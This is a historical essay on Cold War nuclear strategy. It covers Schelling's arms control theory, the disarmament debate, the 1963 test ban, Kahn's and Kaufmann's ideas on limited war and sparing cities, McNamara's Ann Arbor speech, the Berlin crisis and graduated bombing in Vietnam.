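If the aim is to make war less likely, a government has to judge each measure by its effect on the temptation to strike first, and counting weapons is not enough to do that. Big missiles were good if they could sit safely in silos, but bad if their accuracy and power made them better for destroying the other side's silos. A reconnaissance satellite might warn a defender or find targets for an attacker. The two governments might give each other land for radar stations, or agree to leave railways unwatched so that each could hide missiles on trains. Schelling considered it an open question whether the United States should negotiate for "more arms, less arms, different kinds of arms", or for arrangements that left the weapons as they were.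 He added that arms control might cost more than an uncontrolled arms race.

Arms control did not have to be written down. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons late in 1958 without signing an agreement. Each held back because it expected the others to resume if it did. Schelling called this a genuine instance of arms control. At Endicott House, the Harvard lawyer Roger Fisher made the related legal argument that if most countries keep to certain limits for long enough, the practice becomes custom, and breaking it starts to have consequences.

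Schelling acknowledged the drawbacks in the essay. Experts would disagree about almost every measure, and few people in government would follow the reasoning. By the time the two sides had agreed on which missiles to ban, someone might discover that those were the safe ones. Splitting a treaty into parts small enough to analyse could also leave each part too lopsided for one side to accept, while the advantages in a large package might roughly cancel out. Schelling did not solve these problems, which were serious for an approach that depended on analysis.

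### Ten missiles or a thousand

Schelling argued in 1958 that higher limits can be safer, which is easiest to see when one side hides weapons. Suppose a treaty limits each side to the same number of missiles, and one side secretly keeps 30 extra. Each missile fired has an even chance of destroying one on the other side, as in Schelling's arithmetic. The cheating side fires all its missiles in a surprise attack. The invented figures below show the average number of missiles the victim has left.

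| Limit for each side | Attacker's total with 30 hidden | Victim's missiles left if the attacker has not cheated | Victim's missiles left if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,030 | 500 | 492.5 |

With a limit of 10, an attacker that has hidden 30 extra missiles can send four against each of the victim's. The chance that a given missile survives is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, and the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of destroying all ten. With a limit of 1,000, hiding 30 missiles hardly changes anything. To send four against each target, the attacker would have to hide 3,000, which would be far harder. If the limit were zero, a side that hid one bomb would have a nuclear monopoly.

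The result depends heavily on the assumption that each attacking missile has an even chance of a hit. If the ten missiles were in submarines or very strong silos, and each attacking missile had only a 5 per cent chance of destroying one, about eight would survive the attack by 40. A small force can therefore be quite stable if its owner protects it well, and RAND had been recommending such protection since 1954.

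It also leaves out how bad the war would be. Suppose a war with 10 missiles on each side would kill 5 million people and a war with 1,000 on each side would kill 100 million. The larger forces would then save lives on average only if they made war less than one-twentieth as likely. Nobody at Endicott House could estimate the probability of war in either case.

### The case for abolition

Supporters of disarmament believed the strategists had given up on the goal and then redefined it. The chief American peace organisation was the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). One of its founders, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, argued for unilateral disarmament in an essay for the *Daedalus* issue.

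The disarmers argued first that deterrence has to work every year, through every crisis and with every leader. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing within fifty years, and a failure could kill hundreds of millions of people. Safer missiles may lower the annual risk, but the cumulative risk keeps growing as long as the weapons exist. Even Wiesner, who was not a disarmer, wrote in his foreword that another major war would certainly occur if the world drifted along as it was.

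The new definition also made it easy to defend almost any weapon. A government that wanted more missile submarines could now call them a contribution to peace, and so could the companies that built them. Schelling hoped that cooperation with the enemy to improve both sides' forces "may eventually enlist the support of the military services themselves". He saw this as a practical advantage, since a treaty that the military opposed would probably fail in the Senate, but disarmers saw it as reason enough for suspicion. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz called the strategists "new civilian militarists".

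Wilson has since made the charge about the scientists in particular. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, about his book *Strange Stability*, he argues that they represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, sometimes without realising whom they served. He says they always recommended more research to make better weapons and put much effort into showing that disarmament was utopian. Both suited the laboratories they came from, but the case against disarmament may still be correct, so it needs an answer.

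The strategists' answer was mostly about verification. In passages from *On Thermonuclear War* that John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010) reprints, Kahn argued bluntly that the nuclear powers already had large stockpiles and that any of them could hide hundreds of bombs, which keep well and are easy to store. If the agreement then broke down, the cheat would have an enormous advantage. The inspection system would be fixed when the treaty was signed, and an evader would have the whole life of the treaty to find ways around it. Even if inspectors found something, the evidence would probably be ambiguous, and the violator could accuse the other side of having cheated first. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961), Halperin said in December 1961 that two forces able to survive an attack and respond slowly were probably a "safer defense against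 war" than total disarmament.

Schelling added that even if nobody cheated, a disarmed world would need an armed international authority to keep the peace. That authority too might be open to surprise attack, unable to agree on using force, or reduced to threatening massive retaliation that nobody believed.

The disarmers could fairly object that the strategists had a double standard, since they wanted near-perfect inspection before anyone gave up weapons, but Schelling welcomed an uninspected halt in testing. The science advisers' memorandum suggests that this was not simply inconsistent, because monitoring has to be strictest where a hidden violation could change the balance of power before anyone noticed. A few dozen secret bombs in a disarmed world would do that, unlike a few secret tests.

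The difficulty of verification is a much weaker argument against large cuts than against abolition. The United States had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons in 1960. It could have given up most of them before a hidden Soviet cache of a few hundred mattered much, provided that the rest were well protected. The difficulty of verification was therefore a good reason not to go to zero, but it does not explain why the number of weapons kept rising.

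In September 1961, John McCloy for the United States and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet Union agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament. The United States wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, because otherwise nobody could tell how many had been held back. The Soviet Union considered this spying, much the same objection Foster had heard at Geneva. The agreed principles led to no disarmament.

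### Kennedy's officials and the new agency

Schelling and Halperin tried out the chapters of their book on a joint Harvard and MIT seminar while writing it in the autumn of 1960. According to Atkinson, the seminar included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow, Carl Kaysen, Abram Chayes and Rowen, all of whom joined the Kennedy administration, as did Wiesner. Schelling recalled that officials had the book within two weeks of the inauguration. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security* reports that Kennedy called the *Daedalus* issue the "Bible" on its subject.

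Atkinson writes that one can rarely trace the influence of academic research on an administration so directly. But many of the officials who received the book had taken part in discussions of it, and had presumably made up their minds before it reached them. Its effect is easier to see in what they were willing to say in public. Schelling remembered McNamara telling senators that he was pleased the Soviet Union was developing forces that could survive an attack. When some asked why he did not want the enemy to be vulnerable, he answered that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they thought their own forces were in danger.

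The book had less influence on the weapons themselves. Schelling listed the Minuteman missile in its silo and the Polaris submarine among the steps that made deterrence more stable, but Eisenhower had already given both programmes the highest priority for research and development. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines. The theory of stability was a reason to prefer these weapons to bombers on open runways, but not a reason to build 1,000 Minutemen rather than 300.

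Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, providing the permanent staff that the science advisers had asked for after Geneva. But Senator Hubert Humphrey, who wrote on government organisation for the *Daedalus* issue, and McCloy, who drafted the administration's bill, did more than any strategist to get the bill passed. Foster, the head of the Geneva delegation, became the agency's first director.

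The agency's name kept both "arms control" and "disarmament," and the law gave them a single definition: limiting, controlling, reducing or eliminating armaments under international agreement. This definition included abolition, which Schelling had wanted to stop treating as the inevitable goal, but excluded the unwritten restraint he considered most promising. The agency also commissioned work from strategists, including a 1965 study by Halperin that dealt with China. A critical article in The Harvard Crimson later described such work as reflecting a shared American and Soviet interest in preventing other countries from getting the bomb while both remained free to fight conventional wars.

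### The test ban

The first major treaty of the period came instead from fear of radioactive fallout among ordinary people in many countries, especially after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing that year, and SANE campaigned for one from 1957. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, pressed for a two-year ban, and the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests in March 1958. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the weapons, not the tests, were the real danger, but that public opinion demanded an end to testing. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, who had an election coming, kept pressing Eisenhower for a treaty.

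Physicists did the technical work on a test ban. In 1958 a group under Bethe concluded that monitoring stations and mobile inspection teams could police one. Experts from East and West met in Geneva that summer and made some progress on a system. Soon afterwards, American underground tests showed that the confidence they had expected for explosions of 5 kilotons was possible only at 20 kilotons and above. In January 1959 John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which were easier to detect. By April the official American position had moved towards this as a fallback.

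Schelling's standard did not clearly support the test ban. In 1960 he complained that almost nobody had asked whether more testing would produce safer retaliatory weapons or better weapons for a first strike, and he thought the answer "by no means obvious". He argued that testing might even be desirable if it helped to develop defences for missile silos. The informal moratorium on testing, his favourite example of unwritten restraint, did not last. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, less than a year after his essay appeared, and the United States followed within weeks.

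The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had made Kennedy and Khrushchev readier to agree, and leaving out underground tests removed the dispute over inspectors. Wiesner and others from the Cambridge seminars helped Kennedy pursue the treaty, and the new agency worked on it. Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), notes that SANE sometimes helped the arms controllers, and that scientists who preferred disarmament agreed to support arms control for the time being. Strategists could not agree that the ban was stabilising, however, and without the fear of fallout there would have been little pressure for it.

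The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow weapons development, since the United States carried out more nuclear tests underground after 1963 than it had in all the years before.

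## Limited war and the plan to spare cities, 1954 to 1964

The arms control that Schelling and Halperin described could make war between the United States and the Soviet Union less likely, but it offered little to West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, or to the other places that American presidents had promised to defend. Under massive retaliation, the United States relied on the threat of nuclear war to protect those places too. From 1954, the strategists looked for a threat that people would believe.

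### The case for limited war

William Kaufmann was still at Princeton when he circulated "The Requirements of Deterrence" in November 1954. *The Science of Strategy* cites it with a companion essay, "Limited Warfare", from the same 1956 volume. Kaufmann argued that to deter an opponent, a government must convince it that the threat can be carried out, that the damage would outweigh any gain, and that the government would go through with it. Nobody doubted that SAC could destroy Soviet cities, but Soviet and Chinese leaders had reason to doubt that the United States would order it to. They had watched the United States fight in Korea for three years without using an atomic bomb, and in the spring of 1954 they had watched it stand aside while France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu, and with it Indochina.

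If an opponent attacked despite a threat of nuclear retaliation, the president would have to start a nuclear war or back down, and backing down would weaken the next threat. Kaufmann proposed keeping forces that could fight at the level the attacker had chosen. A president can order a division into battle without exposing American cities to destruction, so an opponent has more reason to believe he will do it.

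Brodie reached much the same position by thinking about the hydrogen bomb, which he had studied at RAND before the first American test in 1952. In a magazine article, also in November 1954, he argued that all-out war between two countries with such weapons could serve no political purpose, and that a country that meant to use force would have to learn to use it in small amounts. In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) he added that the restraint had to be deliberate and very large, and that above all both sides had to avoid bombing each other's cities. Governments would limit their aims to keep the war limited, and would often have to settle for less than victory.

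Two books from outside RAND took the argument to a wider public in 1957. Robert Osgood, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, criticized an American habit of treating war as a crusade, to be avoided altogether or fought to total victory. Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* became a bestseller by proposing that the United States fight limited wars with small nuclear weapons. NATO already had evidence against this proposal from a 1955 air exercise called Carte Blanche, which simulated 335 nuclear explosions, mostly in West Germany. NATO estimated that the explosions would kill 1.7 million Germans and wound 3.5 million, without counting fallout. Kissinger had largely abandoned the proposal by 1961.

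### How enemies agree on limits without talking

The strategists took the Korean War as proof that two great powers could fight each other and still hold back. American and Chinese armies fought there from late 1950 until July 1953. American bombers mostly stayed south of the Yalu River on the Chinese border, the communist side did not attack American bases in Japan, and nobody used an atomic bomb. The governments had not negotiated any of these limits.

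Schelling offered an explanation in a 1957 article. He had asked a few dozen people to imagine having to meet someone in New York with no agreed time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he offered an imaginary prize to pairs who named the same side of a coin, 36 people said heads and six said tails. Each person looked for the answer the other would expect.

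Schelling thought that limits in war have to stand out in the same way. A river makes a better boundary than a line 40 miles beyond it. Two armies can recognise a rule against using any poison gas, while a rule that permits a little gas leads to disputes about how much and where. He defended the line between nuclear and conventional weapons on these grounds, because an army that has crossed it has no obvious place to stop, even though a small nuclear bomb may do less damage than a large conventional raid.

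Schelling's respondents had a good deal in common, and most of them knew New York, but the American and Chinese governments had much less shared knowledge to rely on. In October 1950 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing. The troops crossed, and China entered the war. The two sides found most of their limits only after Zhou's warning had failed. President Truman also had a simpler reason for restraint. He wanted to keep his forces for a possible war in Europe.

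The Korean War killed about 36,000 Americans and more than two million Koreans, so it was limited mainly from the point of view of Washington and Moscow. Many American voters and military officers hated it, and the Eisenhower administration had adopted massive retaliation partly to avoid fighting another war like it. The theorists of limited war were therefore recommending that the country prepare for a kind of war it had just decided never to fight again.

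### Kahn's three types of deterrence

Herman Kahn thought that even his colleagues used the word "deterrence" too loosely. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton, he divided it into types:

- Type I deters a direct attack on the United States.
- Type II uses the threat of nuclear attack to deter extreme provocations short of that, such as an invasion of Western Europe.
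- Type III deters lesser provocations with limited, tit-for-tat responses.

Type I deterrence requires only a force that can survive an attack and hit back. Type II is harder, because the president would have to strike first and the country would have to survive the retaliation. Kahn therefore wanted counterforce weapons, fallout shelters and plans to evacuate the cities. He reported asking Americans how many of their own people they would sacrifice to honour the promise to defend Europe. After 15 minutes of discussion, most named a figure between 10 and 60 million.

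Kahn's best-known invention was the Doomsday Machine, a computer that would set off enough bombs to destroy human life if the Soviet Union crossed a stated line. Excerpts in John Wohlstetter's collection list six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine might do well on the first four or five, but nobody could control it, and one mistake would kill everyone. Kahn meant it as a warning to people who thought that making the consequences of failure worse must improve deterrence. He saw a milder form of the same problem in the American promise to protect Europe. "If credible, the threat is too dangerous to be lived with," he wrote, and if the allies did not believe it, it would not protect them. For minor and moderate provocations, he wanted forces fit for limited war, as Kaufmann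 did.

Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) sold 30,000 copies and caused a sensation. One of its tables estimated how long the economy would take to recover from different numbers of American deaths, from one year after 2 million deaths to a century after 160 million. Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and concluded that most would not. James Newman, reviewing the book for *Scientific American*, called it a moral tract on mass murder and wondered whether Kahn really existed. Stanley Kubrick used the book's Doomsday Machine in his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling had briefly advised.

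Newman's anger was understandable, but Kahn was right that a war with 20 million dead is better than one with 100 million, and that somebody in government ought to know what makes the difference. His numbers are easier to attack, since he had no experience of a country recovering from hydrogen bombs. *The Science of Strategy* also criticizes his outlandish scenarios and analogies, including one about lions running loose in a city. Kahn's readers could come away believing that experts understood how to manage such a war.

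### RAND's analysts in the Pentagon

Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company to run the Pentagon in January 1961 and hired several people from RAND. Charles Hitch became comptroller, in charge of the budget. Alain Enthoven, an economist of about thirty, ran systems analysis under him. Henry Rowen worked for Paul Nitze, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for international security affairs, and Kaufmann was a consultant. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor William Kaufmann* (1996), Kaufmann remembered very young people "telling four-star generals what they should be doing", often rudely. Until then civilians had mainly capped the budget and let officers decide how to spend it. McNamara wanted to know what each force was for, and the newcomers, whom everyone called the whiz kids, came up with the questions to ask.

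Shapley suggests in *Promise and Power*, a biography of McNamara, that these advisers also appealed to him because their detached language helped him control his intense emotions about nuclear war. He thought he would have to control those emotions if such a war ever came.

Officials gave McNamara conflicting advice about nuclear strategy within his first weeks. On 26 January the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group briefed him on a study, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises. The study found that the United States could not rely on counterforce attacks to keep damage to itself acceptable, even if it struck first, and that both sides could keep forces able to inflict great damage. The group recommended a strong retaliatory force, and local forces to meet local attacks.

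Kaufmann gave his briefing on 10 February. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Enthoven and Hitch arranged it, and Kaufmann was developing Brodie's older idea of sparing cities. Under his plan, the United States would respond to a Soviet attack by striking bomber bases, missile sites and other military targets while avoiding cities. It would keep a reserve, mainly in submarines, that could still destroy Soviet cities. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare American cities too, and in the pauses between attacks the two governments might agree to stop. Kaufmann recalled a standard estimate of 100 million American dead if the Soviet Union attacked cities, and perhaps 10 million if it avoided them and the United States had some civil defence.

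RAND had some support within the Air Force. The Navy argued that a limited number of Polaris submarines aimed at cities would be enough to deter an attack. Early submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit much else, so a plan to attack military targets gave the Air Force a reason to buy bombers and accurate land-based missiles. LeMay was sympathetic, and the chief of staff sent Kaufmann to Omaha to brief General Power at SAC.

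Power interrupted within minutes. Kaufmann told the National Security Archive that Power called the idea insane and said he would be content if the war left two Americans and one Russian alive. Kaufmann said he hoped one of the Americans would be a woman, and the briefing collapsed. Several hours later, three of Power's generals came to Kaufmann's quarters to say they were appalled. Kaufmann gave this account 35 years afterwards, but it is consistent with SAC's war plan.

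### Revising the war plan

SAC and the Navy had drawn up the first unified plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), in Eisenhower's last year. Kaufmann said it had two options, striking first or striking second, and that they were otherwise much the same. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Kennedy's staff, analysed it in the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). The plan would have sent about 2,300 bombers and missiles with some 3,400 weapons against a single set of targets, which included China whether or not it had joined the war.

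In his State of the Union address in January 1962, Kennedy rejected a posture that left only "inglorious retreat or unlimited retaliation", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*. Kaufmann had made a similar argument in 1954, but the Army, which wanted more soldiers, had been making the same complaint for years. The revised plan of 1962 let a president attack Soviet nuclear forces first, add other military targets, and hold back the attacks on cities.

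The analysts also changed the argument about conventional war. Enthoven told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that American strategy in the 1950s had assumed the Soviet bloc had an overwhelming advantage on land. His office compared men and equipment instead of divisions, and found that a Soviet division was much smaller than an American one. NATO had a real chance of holding its ground without nuclear weapons. When Kaufmann redrafted the government's statement of basic security policy, he changed "nuclear" to "non-nuclear" in a sentence that placed "main, but not sole, reliance" on nuclear weapons. He said you could practically feel the Pentagon shake, but later thought the change had been needlessly provocative.

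According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, the White House liked the idea of initially responding to an attack without nuclear weapons, but thought the May 1961 draft did not adequately address the problems of counterforce. Those problems became public a year later.

### The Ann Arbor speech

McNamara explained the new strategy to NATO ministers in a secret speech in Athens in May 1962 and gave a public version at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor that June. In the public speech, *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) told the graduating students that the aim in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". Forces held in reserve would give an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities. He also wanted the allies to build up their conventional forces, and pointed out that NATO had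 more men under arms than the Soviet Union and its European satellites.

Much of McNamara's speech was about the allies' own nuclear weapons. A campaign that spared cities needed one commander, because a single French bomber attacking Moscow could ruin it. McNamara called small national nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". Britain already had such a force and France was building one. Shapley describes the anger in both countries, and McNamara soon had to explain that he had not meant the British.

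The allies also suspected that American strategists were making nuclear war tolerable for Americans. According to Shapley, McNamara's figures were 25 million dead if both sides avoided cities and 75 million if they did not. West Germans could expect to be among the dead in either case, since many military targets were in central Europe. They preferred a threat so terrible that no war would begin, and were reluctant to pay for a long conventional defence on their own soil. NATO did not formally adopt flexible response until 1967.

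Soviet leaders had a different reason for alarm. A plan to destroy missiles works best for the side that fires first, because a side that fires second may hit only empty launchers. McNamara could answer that in 1962 the Soviet Union would have to hold back many bombers and slow-firing missiles for later attacks, so American retaliation would still have weapons to destroy. But Soviet planners could not tell from the American weapons whether they were meant for a first strike or for retaliation. By Ellsberg's reasoning about critical risk, a larger American counterforce capability gave the Soviets more to lose by waiting in a crisis.

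*The Science of Strategy* reports an argument that McNamara's Ann Arbor speech gave the Soviets another reason to put missiles in Cuba, because it suggested that the Americans knew where the Soviet weapons were. The dates do not fit this argument well, since Khrushchev had decided on the deployment in May, before the speech. The Pentagon had also publicly claimed nuclear superiority the previous October, so the speech can at most have confirmed a fear that Soviet leaders already had.

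The third difficulty was money. Unlike the number of cities, the number of missiles to target grows as the enemy builds more. Suppose again that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To destroy a Soviet missile with better than 90 per cent confidence, the United States has to send four, so every 100 new Soviet missiles require 400 American ones. If the Soviet Union had 300 and the United States fired 1,200, about 19 Soviet missiles would survive, enough to destroy the largest American cities. The Air Force had noticed that McNamara's doctrine required more missiles, and used it to justify requests for thousands of Minutemen and a new bomber.

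During 1963 McNamara told the services they could no longer base their requests on the no-cities strategy, and he moved towards assured destruction, which gave him a fixed standard for deciding how many weapons were enough. The evaluation group had told him in his first week that he could not rely on counterforce to protect the country, and he came to agree after an expensive detour. *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), a magazine's reprint of the address, adds that the public feared limited war would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely, but that planning for it continued. The options Kaufmann had helped put into the war plan outlasted the speech and are the clearest mark RAND's work left on American targeting, although nobody knows whether a president could have used them to stop a nuclear war. Kaufmann said that in twenty years he had seen very little thought given to how a nuclear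 war might end.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

Neither limited war nor the no-cities plan dealt fully with Berlin. The Soviet Union could surround the city with far more troops than NATO could send along the autobahn, and a threat to answer with all-out nuclear war was hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose to start a nuclear war might still take a step that could lead to one, such as sending troops down a blocked road. After that, a frightened officer or a false alarm could bring on the war even if neither government wanted it. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together on a slope that gets steeper, where neither wants to fall but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

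To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that Berlin is worth 6 units to the United States and 3 to the Soviet Union, and that each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The United States would be foolish to accept a loss of 100 to save 6, so the Soviet Union need not believe a plain threat of war. But suppose the United States sends a convoy, creating a 4 per cent chance of war for as long as the Soviet Union blocks the road. Each side's expected loss is then 4, which is more than the Soviet Union can gain but less than Berlin is worth to the United States. The Soviet Union should therefore give way, while the United States would rather run the risk than lose the city.

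The method favours whichever side cares more, so each side has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. The risks also add up, and ten such crises would carry about a one in three chance of nuclear war. Stephen Maxwell, a British critic cited in *The Science of Strategy*, thought Schelling came close to recommending recklessness.

In July 1961 Kennedy needed advice on how to respond to Khrushchev's renewed threat to end Western rights in Berlin. At a National Security Council meeting on 13 July, Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed negotiating until the last moment. In a paper described in The American Prospect (1994), former Secretary of State Dean Acheson called the crisis "a fateful test of wills" and argued that only American readiness for nuclear war would deter Khrushchev. Kennedy preferred to negotiate.

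Schelling's paper, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", reached the president a week later. A covering *Memorandum for the President* (1961) called it "very intelligent" and warned of a "hideous jump" in the Pentagon's plans between conventional fighting and a single all-out nuclear attack. Schelling wanted to fill that gap. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that he thought using nuclear weapons to win a battle around Berlin would be pointless, since the fighting would either pause or grow into general war. He argued that if the United States used them, it should aim to raise the risk of general war until the Soviet Union backed down. "Destroying the target is incidental to the message," he wrote. He thought the United States should be ready to explode a weapon on Soviet territory for this purpose, and should expect the Soviet Union to reply in kind.

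McGeorge Bundy noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy. Nitze was less impressed, and said that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States would then use twelve, until one side decided to launch a full first strike while it still offered an advantage. He called this "a mug's game". Schelling had no good answer. The examples of coins and railway stations in his 1957 article suggested that two sides could recognise a limit, but a Soviet commander with minutes to interpret one explosion could not be sure that it was a message, or that it was the only one.

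In his broadcast on 25 July 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion, largely for conventional forces, and for money for fallout shelters. That autumn Schelling ran crisis games for officials. The Hoover Institution's *Berlin Crisis Game, 1961* (1961) dates one of them, at Camp David, to the end of September. Kaufmann remembered Schelling doing "all sorts of horrible things" to the access routes to Berlin while American, British, French and German players took turns leading the allied side. None of them would do anything that even suggested using nuclear weapons. In real talks soon afterwards, the allied ambassadors approved three stages of non-nuclear response to a blockade and referred the fourth, nuclear stage back to their governments. Kaufmann came away convinced that the West needed stronger conventional forces.

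### Safety and coercion

Schelling wrote the Berlin paper within months of finishing *Strategy and Arms Control*. The book advised both governments to remove every incentive to start a nuclear war, while the paper advised the United States to make one seem more likely. Gavin argues that the two goals were at odds and quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found the same "basic tension" in all the leading strategists. They agreed that all-out nuclear war had become absurd, but they still wanted to use the threat of it for purposes well beyond deterring a nuclear attack.

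In the autumn of 1960 Kaysen sat in Schelling and Halperin's seminar on arms control. A year later, unhappy with the SIOP, he was exploring a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces as an alternative. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his aides briefly considered such a limited first strike in case the Berlin crisis turned violent. McNamara also took conflicting positions. He told senators that he was glad Soviet missiles were becoming harder to destroy, but told students in Ann Arbor that American strategy aimed to destroy them.

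Protected forces give both sides time to back away from a crisis, as Schelling could reply, and that probably mattered in Berlin. But the threat over Berlin depended on some of the danger that arms control was supposed to remove, because moving closer to war would frighten nobody if neither side could lose control. Gavin traces this conflict to American commitments. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe against larger armies and wanted its allies not to build their own bombs. In his account, both aims would have been harder to achieve if it had simply accepted that each side could destroy the other.

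## Vietnam: graduated bombing, prisoner interviews and the Pentagon Papers

Schelling's advice on Berlin had depended on nuclear weapons that nobody wanted to use, but in Vietnam the United States could put pressure on an opponent with conventional bombs. It was defending the government of South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist-led insurgents supported by North Vietnam. By 1964 the insurgents were winning. President Lyndon Johnson's officials wanted to make the North call them off without invading it, which might bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea.

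### Bombing as bargaining

Schelling called this compellence, a word he coined for using threats to make an opponent do something. Deterrence is meant only to keep an opponent from acting, so a government can announce its threat and wait. To compel him, it usually has to start hurting him and continue until he gives way, and he has to believe that the pain will then stop. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly and works only by making people act to avoid it. The damage still to come therefore matters more than the damage already done, which is a reason to begin with small attacks and increase them.

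Suppose that North Vietnam's leaders value victory in the South at 100 units, are sure of winning if they hold out for a year, and lose 5 units a month to bombing. They would lose 60 units by holding out, so they fight on. If the bombing doubles, they would lose 120 and should settle. But if they value victory at 300, even the doubled bombing would have to last more than 30 months to change their minds. The theory provides no way to find out how much they value victory. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, a chapter of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, suggests that Johnson's advisers expected calculated doses of force to produce predictable responses, and judges that they significantly underestimated Hanoi's commitment to winning.

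In August 1964, after a clash at sea in the Gulf of Tonkin, Congress authorised Johnson to use force. The New York Times (1971) revealed that the administration had then secretly sent a Canadian emissary to warn Pham Van Dong, North Vietnam's premier, that the North must halt the insurgencies in South Vietnam and Laos or "suffer the consequences". Rolling Thunder, the sustained bombing of the North, began in March 1965. It started with targets in the southern part of North Vietnam and moved north over several months.

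That May the United States stopped bombing for five days to see how Hanoi would respond. In *When Narratives Clash*, Cooper repeats a Defense Department official's story that Secretary of State Dean Rusk compared the pause to a phone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. The official added that Rusk did not explain why the United States hadn't let the phone ring longer.

The bombing did little to change the war in the South. Hanoi had already decided to send its own troops there, though nobody in Washington knew it yet. Guerrillas needed few supplies, and the North had little industry to lose. By the summer of 1965 the Viet Cong had regained the initiative, according to the Pentagon history excerpted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. In 1966 a group of scientists that included Wiesner and Kistiakowsky, both veterans of the arms control discussions, told McNamara that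 the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war. The North was still fighting when Johnson ended Rolling Thunder in November 1968.

### What the war games had predicted

Officials had foreseen this in a war game. RAND's social scientists had developed political gaming in the 1950s, and Schelling had used it to rehearse the Berlin crisis. From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of games on South-East Asia called Sigma. The game of 6 to 9 April 1964 had three teams of about 15 players each, according to the archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*. In another game late that summer, General Earle Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam, as Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*.

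The American team in these games repeatedly tried and failed to bomb the North into giving up. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the game director's 1964 conclusion that the North could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. Players also foresaw a long war and trouble with American public opinion. That year, Under Secretary of State George Ball asked Rusk why the United States was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown them to be ineffective.

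LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. McNamara thought they paid too much attention to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. His criticism of the method had some merit, because Americans played the North Vietnamese and had to guess how Hanoi would behave. But they guessed better than the officials who relied on damage calculations. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to Johnson.

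### How much of this was Schelling's doing

The journalist Fred Kaplan has made the strongest case against Schelling. In a 2005 *Slate* article, excerpted by History News Network, he wrote that Schelling played a "crucial role" in formulating the strategies of controlled escalation and punitive bombing, and that Johnson and McNamara adopted his concept in early 1964. Schelling's link to the administration was John McNaughton, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for international security affairs. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin describes McNaughton as Schelling's friend and protégé, and also sees the bombing as an application of Schelling's ideas.

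McNaughton thought in terms of moves and countermoves. In a draft plan of 3 September 1964, he proposed actions likely to provoke a military response that would give "good ground for us to escalate if we wished", as quoted in Time's *Pentagon Papers*.

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, more cautiously treats Schelling's theory as one influence among several. Kaplan's own reporting lends this some support. He recounts that when McNaughton asked Schelling for help, the two men could not think of anything the North could visibly stop doing that it could not simply resume once the bombing ended. Schelling advised that a bombing campaign should last no more than three weeks, because if it had not worked by then it never would, but Rolling Thunder lasted more than three and a half years.

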